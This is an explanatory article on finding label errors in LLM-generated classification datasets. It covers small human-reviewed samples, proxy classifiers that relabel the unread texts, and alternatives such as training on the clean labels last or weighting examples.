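# Checking LLM-generated training data with a small human-labelled sample and proxy classifiers

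## Why labels on generated text go wrong

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and not spam, or happy and angry tweets. Builders usually make one by supervised learning, which means collecting thousands of example texts, labelling each with its class, and adjusting a model until it predicts the labels well. Collecting and labelling the examples is often the expensive part, and for private or unusual kinds of text there may be no examples to collect.

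Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write training examples. Researchers showed in 2022 that an LLM can produce a good training set for text classification from descriptions of the classes alone, as *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) recounts. However, some of the texts do not belong to the class that the model builder asked for, and a model trained on them learns the mistake. A person who reads the texts can catch such mistakes, but few builders can pay someone to read everything, so they need to get the most out of a small amount of reading.

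### From a prompt to a label

The recipe is short. The builder writes a prompt that names a type of text and a class, the LLM writes a text, and the class becomes that text's label. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, used prompts of this form:

```
Write a news headline to cover all following elements
Elements: clickbait
News headline: "
```

The LLM continues from the opening quotation mark, and the builder adds whatever headline it produces to the dataset, labelled as clickbait. The builder then replaces "clickbait" with "valid news" in the prompt, runs it again, and keeps alternating until the dataset is large enough. A prompt can also include a few finished examples in the same layout.

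*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of synthetic medical text, calls it label-first generation when the builder sets a label in the prompt, such as the severity of a case, and the LLM writes a message to match. In label-after generation, the LLM writes the text first, and a person or a model then labels it.

The generation-time label is the class named in the prompt. It records what the LLM was asked to write, whereas a label in an ordinary dataset records someone's judgement after reading the text. The label is wrong if the LLM didn't fulfil the request, and the generation process doesn't check whether it did.

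A generated text has a label error when it fits the task but belongs to a different class from the one requested, such as a sober headline about a golf tournament when the builder asked for clickbait. Label accuracy is the share of texts in a dataset whose label is right. Other texts are out of scope, which means they fit none of the classes and can't be fixed by relabelling. Chung and colleagues found a generated headline that consisted of the words "Valid News", a movie review that was only a film title, and the fragment "For what it's worth," among sentences meant to be either subjective or objective.

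The methods for finding such texts use text embeddings, linear classifiers and fine-tuning. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar wording or meaning get similar lists. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class based on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. That sum, often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, can serve as a confidence score, which measures how strongly the classifier favours a class for the text. Fine-tuning takes more work, because the builder has to further train a language model, already trained on a large body of general text, on labelled examples of one task. The task model is the model that the builder finally trains on the generated dataset, and its model accuracy is the share of real test texts that it classifies correctly.

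### Diversity against label accuracy

An LLM that sticks to its most probable words tends to write the same few texts over and over, and a task model that has seen five thousand variations on one movie review is poorly prepared for real ones. Chung and colleagues measured what happens when a builder forces more variety. Their generator was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that is many generations behind the LLMs of 2026, so the results are history as far as the model goes. They worked on eight classification tasks, each with an existing dataset of real texts for comparison:

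| Dataset | Text type in the prompt | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | movie review | positive, negative |
| CB | news headline | clickbait, valid news |
| CARER | emotional tweet | joy, anger, fear, sadness, love, surprise |
| PubMed | sentence from a medical paper | background, objective, methods, results, conclusions |
| SUBJ | sentence from a movie review | subjective, objective |
| FO | sentence | formal, informal |
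| HWU64 | utterance to a chatbot | 18 topics, such as weather, music and alarms |
| COLA | sentence | grammatical, ungrammatical |

For each task, they generated datasets of 5,600 texts (6,922 for SST-2), a size at which model accuracy had levelled off in pilot runs. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model with 109 million parameters, as the task model. To reduce the effect of chance, they generated three datasets for each combination of settings and trained five task models on each dataset.

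The first way of raising diversity was temperature. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. A temperature T turns the probability p<sub>i</sub> of token i into

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so that a high T flattens the distribution. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.3 the LLM picks the less likely one about once in a hundred draws, and at T = 1.3 about once in four. Chung and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3.

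The second way was logit suppression. After each round of generation, the program counted the tokens generated so far and lowered the scores of the hundred most frequent ones in proportion to their frequency. A token that made up 1% or more of the output got the full penalty of −7.5, which at a temperature of 1 cuts its odds by a factor of about 1,800. Words like "great" are frequent in positive reviews because they make the reviews positive, so an LLM that can hardly use them has a harder time writing text that matches its label.

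Both methods raised diversity, measured as the average distance between the embeddings of texts in a dataset. Both also lowered label accuracy, suppression more than temperature. For this measurement, GPT-3 itself judged the labels for SST-2 and a BERT classifier trained on real data judged the rest, with no human review. Suppression also made the generated texts less like the real ones. Starting generation from 18 real examples, or 15 for PubMed, made the texts more like the real ones and improved label accuracy.

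Both ways of adding variety, high temperature and suppression, still improved model accuracy over a low temperature alone. Using both raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points over using neither, which was about as well as high temperature did by itself. Suppression helped most on clickbait and SST-2, where label accuracy was high enough that losing some did less harm.

Chung and colleagues then fitted a linear regression that predicted model accuracy from three properties of the dataset. The coefficients were 0.48 for label accuracy, 0.23 for diversity and 0.20 for similarity to the real texts, all statistically significant. Label accuracy is a share and diversity is a distance, so the coefficients show that label accuracy matters twice as much as diversity only if the regression put them on a common scale. Easy tasks may also have both accurate labels and accurate task models without one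 causing the other. In the regression, higher label accuracy and greater diversity both went along with a better task model, but generation settings that improved one worsened the other.

Later work suggests that temperature affects variety less than it first appeared to. In *ELTEX* (2025), a framework for generating texts in specialised domains, output could be repetitive at temperatures up to 0.6 and often broke the requested format at 0.9 and above, which left a narrow range in between. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports that temperature has a moderate effect on diversity and a limited effect on next-word prediction accuracy. According to *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), output often lacks variety even at high randomness. Builders can vary the prompt instead. For *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026),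 Aperstein and Apartsin generated 10,000 course reviews, drawing the labels separately from circumstances such as course level, time of semester and writing style, so that the same label appears in many settings.

### Errors that repeat

Wrong labels often come in batches, which makes them harder for a task model to average away than random errors. When Chung and colleagues asked GPT-3 for "background" sentences from medical papers, without suppression or real examples, many of the results began "The purpose of this study was". Such sentences belong in the task's "objective" class. Suppression and higher temperatures usually increase diversity but lower label accuracy. Here they increased both, because GPT-3 used that opening less often.

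The tweet datasets show the same pattern of out-of-scope items. At temperatures of 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 683 tweets per dataset, about 12%, began "No matter what" and went on to give advice about hard times. These tweets don't express the writer's own emotion, so none of the six classes applies. At 1.3, the number fell to 32, but about 3,000 tweets began "I'm so", and the dataset as a whole was less varied than at 0.7.

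Grammaticality was the worst case. Label accuracy on COLA was about 50%, which is chance level for two classes. Another model judged the labels, and if it was guessing, the measured accuracy would be about 50% however good the labels were. But if the judge had some skill and its errors fell evenly, a result of 50% means the labels were no better than chance. Suppression still made these sentences more varied, but model accuracy hardly changed.

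Wrong labels do more harm when they follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern. Khan and Misri (2026) tested this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* by deliberately corrupting labels. They fine-tuned Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters, on 2,818 generated texts such as support requests, and scored it on 1,065 others. With the original labels it reached 86.9%. Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong ones made no detectable difference, and replacing 20% lowered the score by 3.4 points. Moving 20% of the labels to the class most easily confused with the right one, so that questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords, lowered the score by 7.4 points.

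Each of those figures comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri picked the confusable classes by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. They also trained a simpler classifier, based on word and character counts, three times on the same spoiled labels. It lost 6.9 points with the random errors and 10.1 with the confusable ones. Confusable errors therefore look clearly more harmful than random ones, but the factor of two is less certain.

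### How common the errors are now, and what reading costs

Wrong labels have become rare on some tasks. For *FormalRx* (2026), a project on faulty translations of mathematics into formal code, people inspected 200 generated examples from 28 categories of error and found 196 correctly labelled. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 5%. Khan and Misri had a model choose the answer for each generated text without knowing the intended one, and dropped every mismatch. An independent LLM still disagreed with 3.5% of the labels on the held-out texts. When it chose a different option, about half the time it was the one most easily confused with the intended answer.

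Labels go wrong more often when the distinctions between classes are finer. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write answers to exam questions in eight classes, from exactly right through partly right to contradictory, with a separate instruction for each class. Human annotators then relabelled 1,638 of the answers. Their agreement with the generation-time labels was 0.779 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With eight classes of nearly equal size, this means the labels matched on roughly four answers in five. Much of the disagreement was between neighbouring classes, and some of it will be annotator error, since only one person read each answer.

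Other recent figures vary widely. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports label accuracy of 92.6% for its product descriptions, but 79.3% in the weakest class. In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (Monfared, Flek and Karimi, 2026), a fine-tuned model found the intended sentiment in 73% of the restaurant sentences generated with plain prompting. Annotators of Aperstein and Apartsin's course reviews confirmed that a declared topic was present in 70% of cases and carried the declared sentiment in only 38%, although an LLM audit of a smaller, regenerated batch rated four different generators much higher. The error rate depends heavily on the task, the class and the generator, so a builder cannot look it up and someone has to read at least some of the texts.

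Reading every generated text is slow. Yotkova and colleagues' two annotators labelled at least 2,991 short items in about 24 hours of combined work. At that pace, reading 5,600 texts once would take up to 45 hours. Human labelling can also cost far more than generation. Scarinci and colleagues call a full human review of their 12,726 products, in four languages, prohibitively expensive. Aperstein and Apartsin spent about US$0.44 generating 10,000 reviews. They estimate that human labels for them, with three people on every decision at US$0.08 each, would cost around US$5,000, more than ten thousand times as much.

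## A small sample stands in for full review

A builder with 5,600 generated texts might read 180 of them, about 3%, which would take an hour and a half at the pace of Yotkova and colleagues' annotators. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people labelled 3,000 simpler items, movie-review sentences for SST-2, in about 1,000 minutes at a cost of $221 to $300. At that rate, 180 sentences would take an hour and cost less than $20. The builder would still need some way to apply the corrections to the 5,420 unread texts.

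A proxy classifier is a lightweight classifier that the builder trains on the reviewed texts and then runs on the unread ones in the reviewer's place. The case for using one is that wrong labels repeat. If a reviewer moves a handful of GPT-3's "The purpose of this study was" sentences from "background" to "objective", a classifier trained on those corrections can move the rest. An error that affects 5% of the texts will appear about nine times in a sample of 180, and a sample of 90 has only a 1% chance of missing it. A small sample can't reveal one-off errors, but Khan and Misri found that those do less harm.

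A few dozen examples can be enough to train the classifier because the embeddings already place similar texts close together. The examples only have to show where one class ends and the next begins. *DALL* (2026), which presents a system for labelling text interactively, cites evidence that small models trained on a little expert-labelled data soon label text better than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is a weak baseline by 2026 standards, and the small models were helped by active learning, in which a program picks the texts for people to label. The result still suggests that a classifier can learn a task from few labels.

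The labels also show how the builder defines the classes. If the builder counts a mildly teasing headline as valid news, a classifier trained on the labels can learn that distinction, which wasn't available to the LLM that wrote the headlines. Once the sample is labelled, correcting fifty thousand texts takes no more human time than correcting five thousand.

### The procedure

Chung and colleagues tested this method on the datasets they had generated with GPT-3. It runs after generation has finished:

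1. Sample 90, 180 or 270 of the generated texts. This is the initial sample.
2. Read each one and label it with the class it really belongs to, whatever the prompt asked for.
3. Compute a BERT embedding of every text in the dataset, read or unread.
4. For each class, train a linear support vector classifier. The reviewed texts of that class are the positive examples, and all the other reviewed texts are the negative ones.
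5. Run every classifier on every unread text, so that each text has one confidence score per class.
6. Combine each score with the generation-time label, using the formula below.
7. Give the text the class with the highest final score.
8. Fine-tune the task model on the whole dataset with its new labels.

A support vector classifier is a linear classifier whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the positive and negative examples, while allowing a few examples to fall on the wrong side. BERT only supplies the embeddings at this stage and needs no further training, so the proxy classifiers take very little computing.

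Chung and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each class instead of a simpler single classifier that chooses among all of them. Separate classifiers tended to be more reliable in their pilot runs when there were many classes, though they give no figures for the pilots. This approach also makes it easy to add a classifier for out-of-scope items, but it doesn't solve the shortage of examples. With 18 chatbot topics, a sample of 90 contains about five positive examples per topic, and partial review did bring smaller gains on the tasks with many classes.

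Label replacement, the correction of wrong generation-time labels, can leave the classes unequal in size. The builder may have asked for equal numbers of each class, but the numbers change when a few hundred texts move from "background" to "objective". Chung and colleagues tried training the proxy classifiers partway through generation, so that the LLM could write more texts for whichever class was short. They noticed that early batches are less varied, so proxy classifiers trained on them could be worse. They also noticed that if most of the true "objective" sentences came from prompts that asked for "background", the "objective" class would consist largely of one kind of sentence, however many it contained. They went back to correcting labels after generation.

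### The score

For each class i, the final score is

$$S_i = w \times g_i + (1 - w) \times p_i$$

Here g<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the prompt named class i and 0 otherwise, and p<sub>i</sub> is the proxy classifier's confidence in that class. The weight w, which Chung and colleagues set to 0.3, is the share of the score that goes to the generation-time label. They kept that label because a proxy classifier can be wrong and would otherwise replace a correct label with an incorrect one.

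Take a task with three classes and a prompt that asked for a "background" sentence. GPT-3 wrote "The purpose of this study was to compare two treatments for migraine." Suppose the proxy classifiers return the confidences in this table:

| Class | Named in the prompt | Proxy confidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| background | yes | 0.25 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475 |
| objective | no | 0.85 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 |
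| methods | no | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.210 |

The sentence moves to "objective". The confidences don't add up to 1 because each comes from a separate classifier. At this weight, a sentence moves only if another class's confidence is more than 0.43 higher than its current class's. If the confidence for "objective" had been 0.60, its final score would have been 0.42 and the sentence would have stayed in "background".

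The formula works as intended only if the confidences are on a suitable scale. The raw output of a support vector classifier is a positive or negative number that reflects how far a text lies from the boundary, and it has no fixed limits. Chung and colleagues call p<sub>i</sub> a confidence score but don't specify how they scaled it. If the scores ran from −3 to 3, a bonus of 0.3 for the generation-time label would seldom change the outcome, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it often would. Anyone repeating the method has to choose a scale, and a common choice is to fit a logistic curve that turns the raw output into a probability.

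### Where the method comes from

Self-training is one of the oldest ways to extend a small set of labels. A builder trains a classifier on the labelled texts, uses it to label many unlabelled ones, and trains a new classifier on both. In *Generate, Annotate, and Learn* (2021), He, Nassar and colleagues trace the technique to 1965 and apply it to generated text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on a task's texts without the labels, generated up to 40 times as many new texts, and labelled these with a classifier trained on the real data. They advise ignoring any class named in the prompt, which amounts to setting w to 0.

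Their analysis also shows the weakness of self-training. Nothing corrects a classifier that learns only from its own predictions, so the original human labels have to stay in the training data. The proxy method is less circular because the generation-time label is a second source of information about each text, and the task model is larger than the classifiers that correct its labels. But if a proxy classifier makes the same mistake on many unread texts, the task model will still learn it.

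The other precursor is interactive machine learning, in which people repeatedly correct a model and see the effect immediately. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the term to human-computer interaction research in 2003. Fails and Olsen built Crayons, a program that separates an object in a picture from its background. The user brushes over a few pixels of each, the program classifies the rest, and the user adds strokes where the result is wrong. In the proxy method, a person also labels a small sample and leaves the rest to classifiers, but there is only one round. The reviewer never sees the proxy classifiers' results, so a mistake that would be obvious on the screen in Crayons can enter the training data unnoticed.

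### The label-replacement experiment

Chung and colleagues applied label replacement to the datasets from their diversity study, which covered the same eight tasks. They focused on the lowest and highest temperatures, 0.3 and 1.3, each with and without logit suppression, and combined the results for datasets that started from real examples with those for datasets that did not.

A simulated reviewer, which is a strong model used in place of a person, did all the relabelling. For seven of the tasks it was a BERT classifier. For SST-2 it was GPT-3 with a few labelled examples in its prompt, which was more accurate than BERT on that task. The study of diversity had used the same models to measure label accuracy.

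The experiment had two arms. In the first, the simulated reviewer relabelled every text. In the second, it labelled 90, 180 or 270 texts, and proxy classifiers handled the rest. The second arm's results depend on which texts are sampled, so Chung and colleagues drew five samples from each dataset and trained one task model per sample. The first arm involved no sampling, so they trained five task models on each relabelled dataset. With three datasets per combination of settings, each arm produced 15 accuracy figures for each task and combination.

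Two numbers from the first arm are prominent in the results. Relabelling every text raised model accuracy by 14.4 percentage points on datasets generated with both high temperature and suppression. And once every text had been relabelled, datasets generated with both methods gave task models 17.8 points more accurate than datasets generated with neither. Without relabelling, that difference was 9.4 points. Together these figures give the average accuracy in all four cases, measured from the worst one:

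| | Neither diversity method | Both diversity methods |
|---|---|---|
| Generation-time labels kept | 0 | +9.4 |
| Every text relabelled | +6.0 | +23.8 |

The 6.0 is not in the paper but follows from the other figures. It means correcting all the labels helped more than twice as much on varied texts as on repetitive ones. Consistent with this, six of the eight tasks had low-diversity datasets where relabelling made the labels much more accurate but barely improved the task model.

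These numbers all come from relabelling either everything or nothing, so they don't measure the proxy method. Chung and colleagues plot the proxy results as curves without printing the values. On average across the tasks, label accuracy and model accuracy both rose with the number of texts inspected. But on sentiment, where most labels were already right, the proxy classifiers could make things worse.

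The clearest proxy result is a comparison with few-shot classification by GPT-3. A builder who can afford to call an LLM for every text can skip the task model and have the LLM classify the texts. Here, GPT-3's prompt contained 18 labelled examples (15 for PubMed), followed by the text to classify. On average, task models trained on the uncorrected datasets were less accurate than GPT-3, but with both diversity methods on and 180 texts inspected, the task models were more accurate.

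However, that average covers tasks with very different results. On tweets, chatbot requests and medical sentences, some task models beat few-shot GPT-3 before any relabelling. On clickbait, formality and subjectivity, they beat it only with relabelling, and formality is the only one of these where Chung and colleagues report that partial review was enough. They list neither sentiment nor grammaticality among the tasks where the task models won. The task models' average could therefore pass few-shot GPT-3's at 180 texts even though partial review changed the winner on few individual tasks.

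Partial review also changed which generation settings were best. Suppression had added almost no benefit at a high temperature, but it began to help once proxy classifiers corrected the labels, and it helped more as the number of inspected texts grew. A builder who plans to review a sample can therefore generate more varied text. Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment on formality and chatbot requests with a differently worded prompt and found similar trends.

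### What a simulated reviewer leaves out

Simulating the reviewer made the experiment feasible, because relabelling every dataset by hand would have meant reading more than two million texts. But the results don't account for human reviewers getting tired, labelling the same text differently on different occasions, or needing time to do the work.

Label accuracy was measured against the simulated reviewer's own labels, so a fully relabelled dataset scores close to 100% by construction, and a proxy-corrected dataset's score measures its agreement with that reviewer. Model accuracy is better evidence because it is measured on real test texts with their original labels. The sentiment results are harder to interpret even on this measure, because GPT-3 wrote the training reviews, relabelled them, and was also the few-shot baseline.

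Real annotators make more mistakes than most simulations allow for. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired nine or ten online workers for each of three datasets and had each worker label the same 3,000 texts. Average accuracy was 74.1% on news articles, 78.6% on consumer complaints and 56.5% on film plots, and it varied widely between workers. Workers could decline to label a text, and did so for 3% to 8% of them. If a fifth of the labels in an initial sample of 180 were wrong, the proxy classifiers would learn from 36 mislabelled examples.

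Every worker mislabelled the same 89 news articles, including one about currency traders' gloomy view of the dollar. The dataset labels it "world", but nine workers chose "business" and one chose "sports". Asking more people wouldn't have helped, and a proxy classifier trained on such labels would spread the mistake to every similar article, just as it spreads a correction.

These figures probably overstate the problem for builders who label the sample themselves. Many readers would say that the nine workers were right and the dataset was wrong. When builders label texts for their own task, their reading decides what counts as correct, so the only errors left are from carelessness and inconsistency. Builders who hire annotators have to get their definitions across, so the crowd figures are a fair warning for them. They may also get better results by buying fewer labels of higher quality.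 On the film plots, Totakura and colleagues compared ways of spending a fixed budget. The best method, which involved paying several workers to label each text, yielded about four labelled texts per round, three of them correct. The worst yielded about 28, with 13 correct.

The number of texts inspected also doesn't show how long they take to review. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) point out that simulations treat every item as equally quick to label, although items that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. This is less of a problem when reviewers inspect an ordinary sample rather than the hardest texts in the dataset. But the high-diversity datasets, where relabelling helped most, contain the most unusual texts, which are probably slower to judge.

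Labellers can also get bored. *Power to the People*, which Saleema Amershi co-wrote, describes a study by Cakmak in which people taught a robot by answering its questions. They found the constant questions annoying, and some said they had begun to "turn their brain off". Labelling 180 short texts takes about an hour and isn't much like teaching a robot, so fatigue may matter little at that size. It would matter more for a builder who repeats the exercise for every new dataset.

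Simulating the annotator can make results look better or worse than they would be with a human. In an image-labelling experiment in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017), a simulated annotator led to better classifiers than a human one in all six comparisons. This was probably because the simulated annotator and the classifier were both support vector machines, which made the labels easy for the classifier to learn. Totakura and colleagues saw the opposite. On the news articles, two of the best methods passed 89% accuracy with human labels but peaked at about 88% when ten simple models supplied the labels. Those models had learned from the same 500 examples as the main classifier, so their labels could add little.

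The label-replacement experiment looks more like the 2017 case. For seven tasks, the simulated reviewer, the embeddings and the task model were all based on BERT, and the reviewer had been trained on thousands of real texts from the same source as the test set. The gains are therefore probably somewhat overstated. A careful person might still label some of the tasks better than BERT, but Chung and colleagues' results could not show this, because a task model trained on the simulated reviewer's labels is unlikely to surpass the reviewer.

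### Newer versions

Training small models on LLM-written text is still worthwhile with better generators, at least on some tasks. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3 70B, an open model from 2024, write 200 texts per class for four tasks in 11 languages. Small models trained on these texts classified about 10 percentage points more accurately, on average, than Llama-3 70B itself. But fine-tuned small models didn't beat it on sentiment, and the gains were smallest in English and German. The LLM judged the quality of its own texts, and the researchers checked a subset by hand and generated more where necessary. They did not train anything on the results of that check.

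Other projects use proxy classifiers in a different role. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports that most methods for generating tabular data use a model to correct the labels because manual correction costs too much. That model is usually trained on the original real data, which someone building a dataset from scratch doesn't have. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes several systems in which an LLM labels existing data, a verifier scores each label, and people redo the doubtful ones. In one of them, the verifier is a support vector machine, a random forest or a BERT model trained on human labels. It helps decide which labels people should check next, whereas Chung and colleagues' proxy classifiers make the final decision.

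The closest successor is *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025), a project on detecting health advice in chatbot output. It took existing sentences, had Llama-3.1-8B write a question that each sentence might answer, and then had the model answer that question. The new text can have a different label from the original sentence. Only 18% of the texts generated from health-advice sentences in one collection, and 54% in the other, ended up labelled as health advice.

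To label the texts, Cheng and colleagues first sorted them with a classifier trained on the original sentences. They then grouped similar texts into clusters, 20 by default, had a person label only the text at the centre of each cluster, and gave that label to the rest of the cluster. This takes even less reading than a sample of 90, but it relies even more heavily on similar texts having the same label. Spot checks of two texts per cluster found label accuracies of 87.5%, 90% and 100% for the three collections. Each check covered only about 40 texts, so the true accuracy for the lowest-scoring collection could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%. Most of the errors were texts about health that gave no advice, which can easily be similar to texts that do.

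The finished detector, which has 400 million parameters, reached 85.3% accuracy on a benchmark. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, reached 81.6%. Cheng and colleagues did not train a detector on the same texts with labels assigned in a different way, so the result can't show how much the clustering contributed.

The largest application, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), checked preference pairs rather than text classes. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers use such pairs to train reward models, which score an LLM's answers during its training. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs that people had verified, and used it as a stand-in for human judgement on millions of others. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with at least one other automatic judge,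 and about 5 million pairs passed. They also applied label replacement to pairs that had failed their checks, which here meant marking the other answer as better. Adding these pairs back to the training data improved the final models.

In a test on one early round of the project, adding pairs that only an LLM had filtered raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. Because people checked the pairs themselves, the 2.3 points, like the 14.4 points in Chung and colleagues' experiment, measure the value of full review, not of a proxy trained on a sample.

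## Other ways to spend the same human effort

A builder can label about 180 texts in an hour or two. Chung and colleagues used that many labels to train proxy classifiers. The builder could instead train the task model on the labels directly, judge whole groups of texts at once, or read only the texts whose labels look doubtful. Researchers have mostly tested these options separately and on different data, so the choice depends largely on how common the errors are and how they are spread through the dataset.

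### Training on the labels directly

The case for the simplest option comes from research on weak supervision, in which a builder has plenty of real texts and labels them with simple rules, for example by marking every review that contains "terrible" as negative. The rules make mistakes, and researchers devised elaborate training methods to reduce the effect of these mistakes. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) showed that these methods relied on correct labels to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. Without those labels, none of the methods did much better than the rules themselves.

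A builder who has correct labels anyway could train on them directly. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with five elaborate methods on eight datasets: four for classifying texts, two for identifying how two things in a sentence are related, and two for tagging names. All the models started from RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT. Fine-tuning on the correct labels alone beat the other methods in almost every case.

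Fine-tuning needed few labels to overtake COSINE, one of the strongest of the elaborate methods. COSINE was still ahead with fewer than five examples per class, but fine-tuning overtook it with 10 per class on three of the four text classification datasets, and with 10 to 20 on the relation datasets. Tagging names took more labels, with 50 sentences needed on one dataset and 400 on the other. Even 400 was only 0.3% of the number of rule-labelled sentences that COSINE had learned from.

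One of the five methods, MLC, closely resembles label replacement. It uses the correct labels to train a second model that corrects the noisy ones, then trains the classifier on the corrected labels. If direct training beats MLC, it might beat proxy classifiers too. A sample of 180 provides 90 examples per class on a two-class task and 10 per class on Chung and colleagues' 18 chatbot topics, which was usually enough for Zhu and colleagues. Neither arm of the label-replacement experiment trained a task model on the reviewed texts alone, so the results don't show how much the 5,420 unread texts added.

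Training a model directly on the human-labelled sample is most attractive to builders who have real texts to label. Zhu and colleagues' texts were all real, and only the labels were unreliable, so ten correct labels per class meant ten real examples per class. A person who reviews a generated dataset is labelling generated texts. A model trained on 180 of those learns from no real text and from only a small part of the dataset's variety.

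### Noisy data first, clean data after

Zhu and colleagues also tested a way to use both kinds of label, which they call continuous fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the noisy data in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training the same model on the small set of correct labels.

When every method included this second step, plain fine-tuning matched or beat the two best elaborate methods on all eight datasets, even with only five correct labels per class. The noisy data helped less as the number of correct labels grew. With 50 correct labels per class, or 500 sentences for tagging names, training on the noisy data first improved results by less than 1% over training on the correct labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

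The first step does less harm than expected because a well-pretrained model learns the general pattern before it learns the mistakes. Zhu and colleagues checked this by comparing RoBERTa with versions pretrained on much less text. A version pretrained on a small amount of text fitted the noisy labels faster than the true ones. The full version, early in training, predicted the true labels better than the noisy labels it was learning from. The second step then moves the model away from any mistakes it has learned.

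Saving the reviewed texts for a final round of training is a strong baseline for proxy classifiers. It takes no extra reading and very little computing. In the proxy method, the 180 reviewed texts are mixed with 5,420 others, so they make up 3% of the training data, and each has no more weight than an unread text. A builder can also combine the two methods by correcting the unread labels with proxies first and then finishing training on the reviewed texts. Chung and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

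Corrections help more than confirmations in the second step. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of correct labels that were confirmations, meaning they agreed with the noisy labels. Results were best when about half agreed and fell substantially when more than 70% did. On most datasets, a set made up entirely of corrections still worked well. If a generator gets 90% of its labels right, a random sample of 180 has about 162 confirmations and 18 corrections, which puts the share of confirmations well above 70%. The 70% figure may not carry over to LLM-written text, because simple rules make especially regular mistakes, and examples that a rule happens to label correctly can reinforce it. But the results suggest that a reviewer who could find the wrong labels would gain more from the same amount of reading than one who sampled at random.

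### How far a few hundred real texts go

Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, found a gentler way to use a small set of real, labelled texts. They kept every generated text and its generation-time label, but varied how much each text counted in training. The weight of text x<sub>i</sub> with label y<sub>i</sub> is

$$\frac{P'(y_i \mid x_i)}{Q(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

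Each generated text is weighted by P′/Q, where P′ is the probability that a BERT model trained on the real texts gives to the text's label, and Q is the probability from a BERT model trained on the generated texts. (This weight is separate from w in Chung and colleagues' formula.) For example, if a generated tweet is labelled "ironic" and the real-text model gives that label a probability of 0.9 while the generated-text model gives it 0.6, the tweet has a weight of 1.5. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, its weight is 0.25.

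The numerator does a proxy classifier's job, since it lowers the influence of labels that a model trained on trusted examples finds unlikely. The denominator raises the influence of texts that aren't typical of the generated data, which protects variety. Kuo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write more than 3,000 texts for each of three tasks: the sentiment of financial news, irony in tweets, and whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each task they also had 200 to 400 real texts. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting BERT models on real test texts, in per cent:

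| Training data | Financial news | Irony | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set only | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Generated texts, all counted equally | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Generated texts, weighted | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| Full real training set | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

On two of the three tasks, training on a few hundred real texts worked slightly better than training on thousands of generated ones. Weighting scored 2.7 to 5.0 points higher than training on the better of the two sources alone. Removing the denominator lowered accuracy on financial news only from 82.1% to 81.4%, so most of the improvement there came from the model trained on real texts.

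The irony results suggest that a weak proxy can still help. The real-text model was right on only 62.5% of the test tweets, yet weighting the generated tweets by its predictions improved the task model by 5 points. A poor classifier may do less harm when it adjusts a text's influence than when it replaces the label. However, training on the full real set also worked badly on irony, worse than training on unweighted generated tweets, so the benchmark's training tweets may not closely resemble its test tweets. The main comparison also omits the two-step baseline of training on the generated texts and then on the real ones.

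A builder who can collect real texts might skip generation entirely. Pecher and colleagues compared human-labelled real texts with an equal number of texts written by Llama-3 70B. Small models fine-tuned on either kind did about equally well with up to roughly 100 examples, although the paper's conclusion gives a limit nearer 50. Beyond that, models trained on real texts kept improving, while those trained on generated texts levelled off. At 400 examples the gap was up to 5 points in English and German and up to 10 points in the other languages. Models trained on real texts also ended up worse than guessing less often.

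Comparing equal numbers of real and generated examples understates the value of generated text, because another thousand generated examples cost almost nothing. But if the benefit has levelled off, more examples of the same kind won't help much. Pecher and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a lack of variety, and they had done nothing to encourage variety. Their real data differed from the generated data in both texts and labels, so correcting the labels of generated texts would close only part of the gap.

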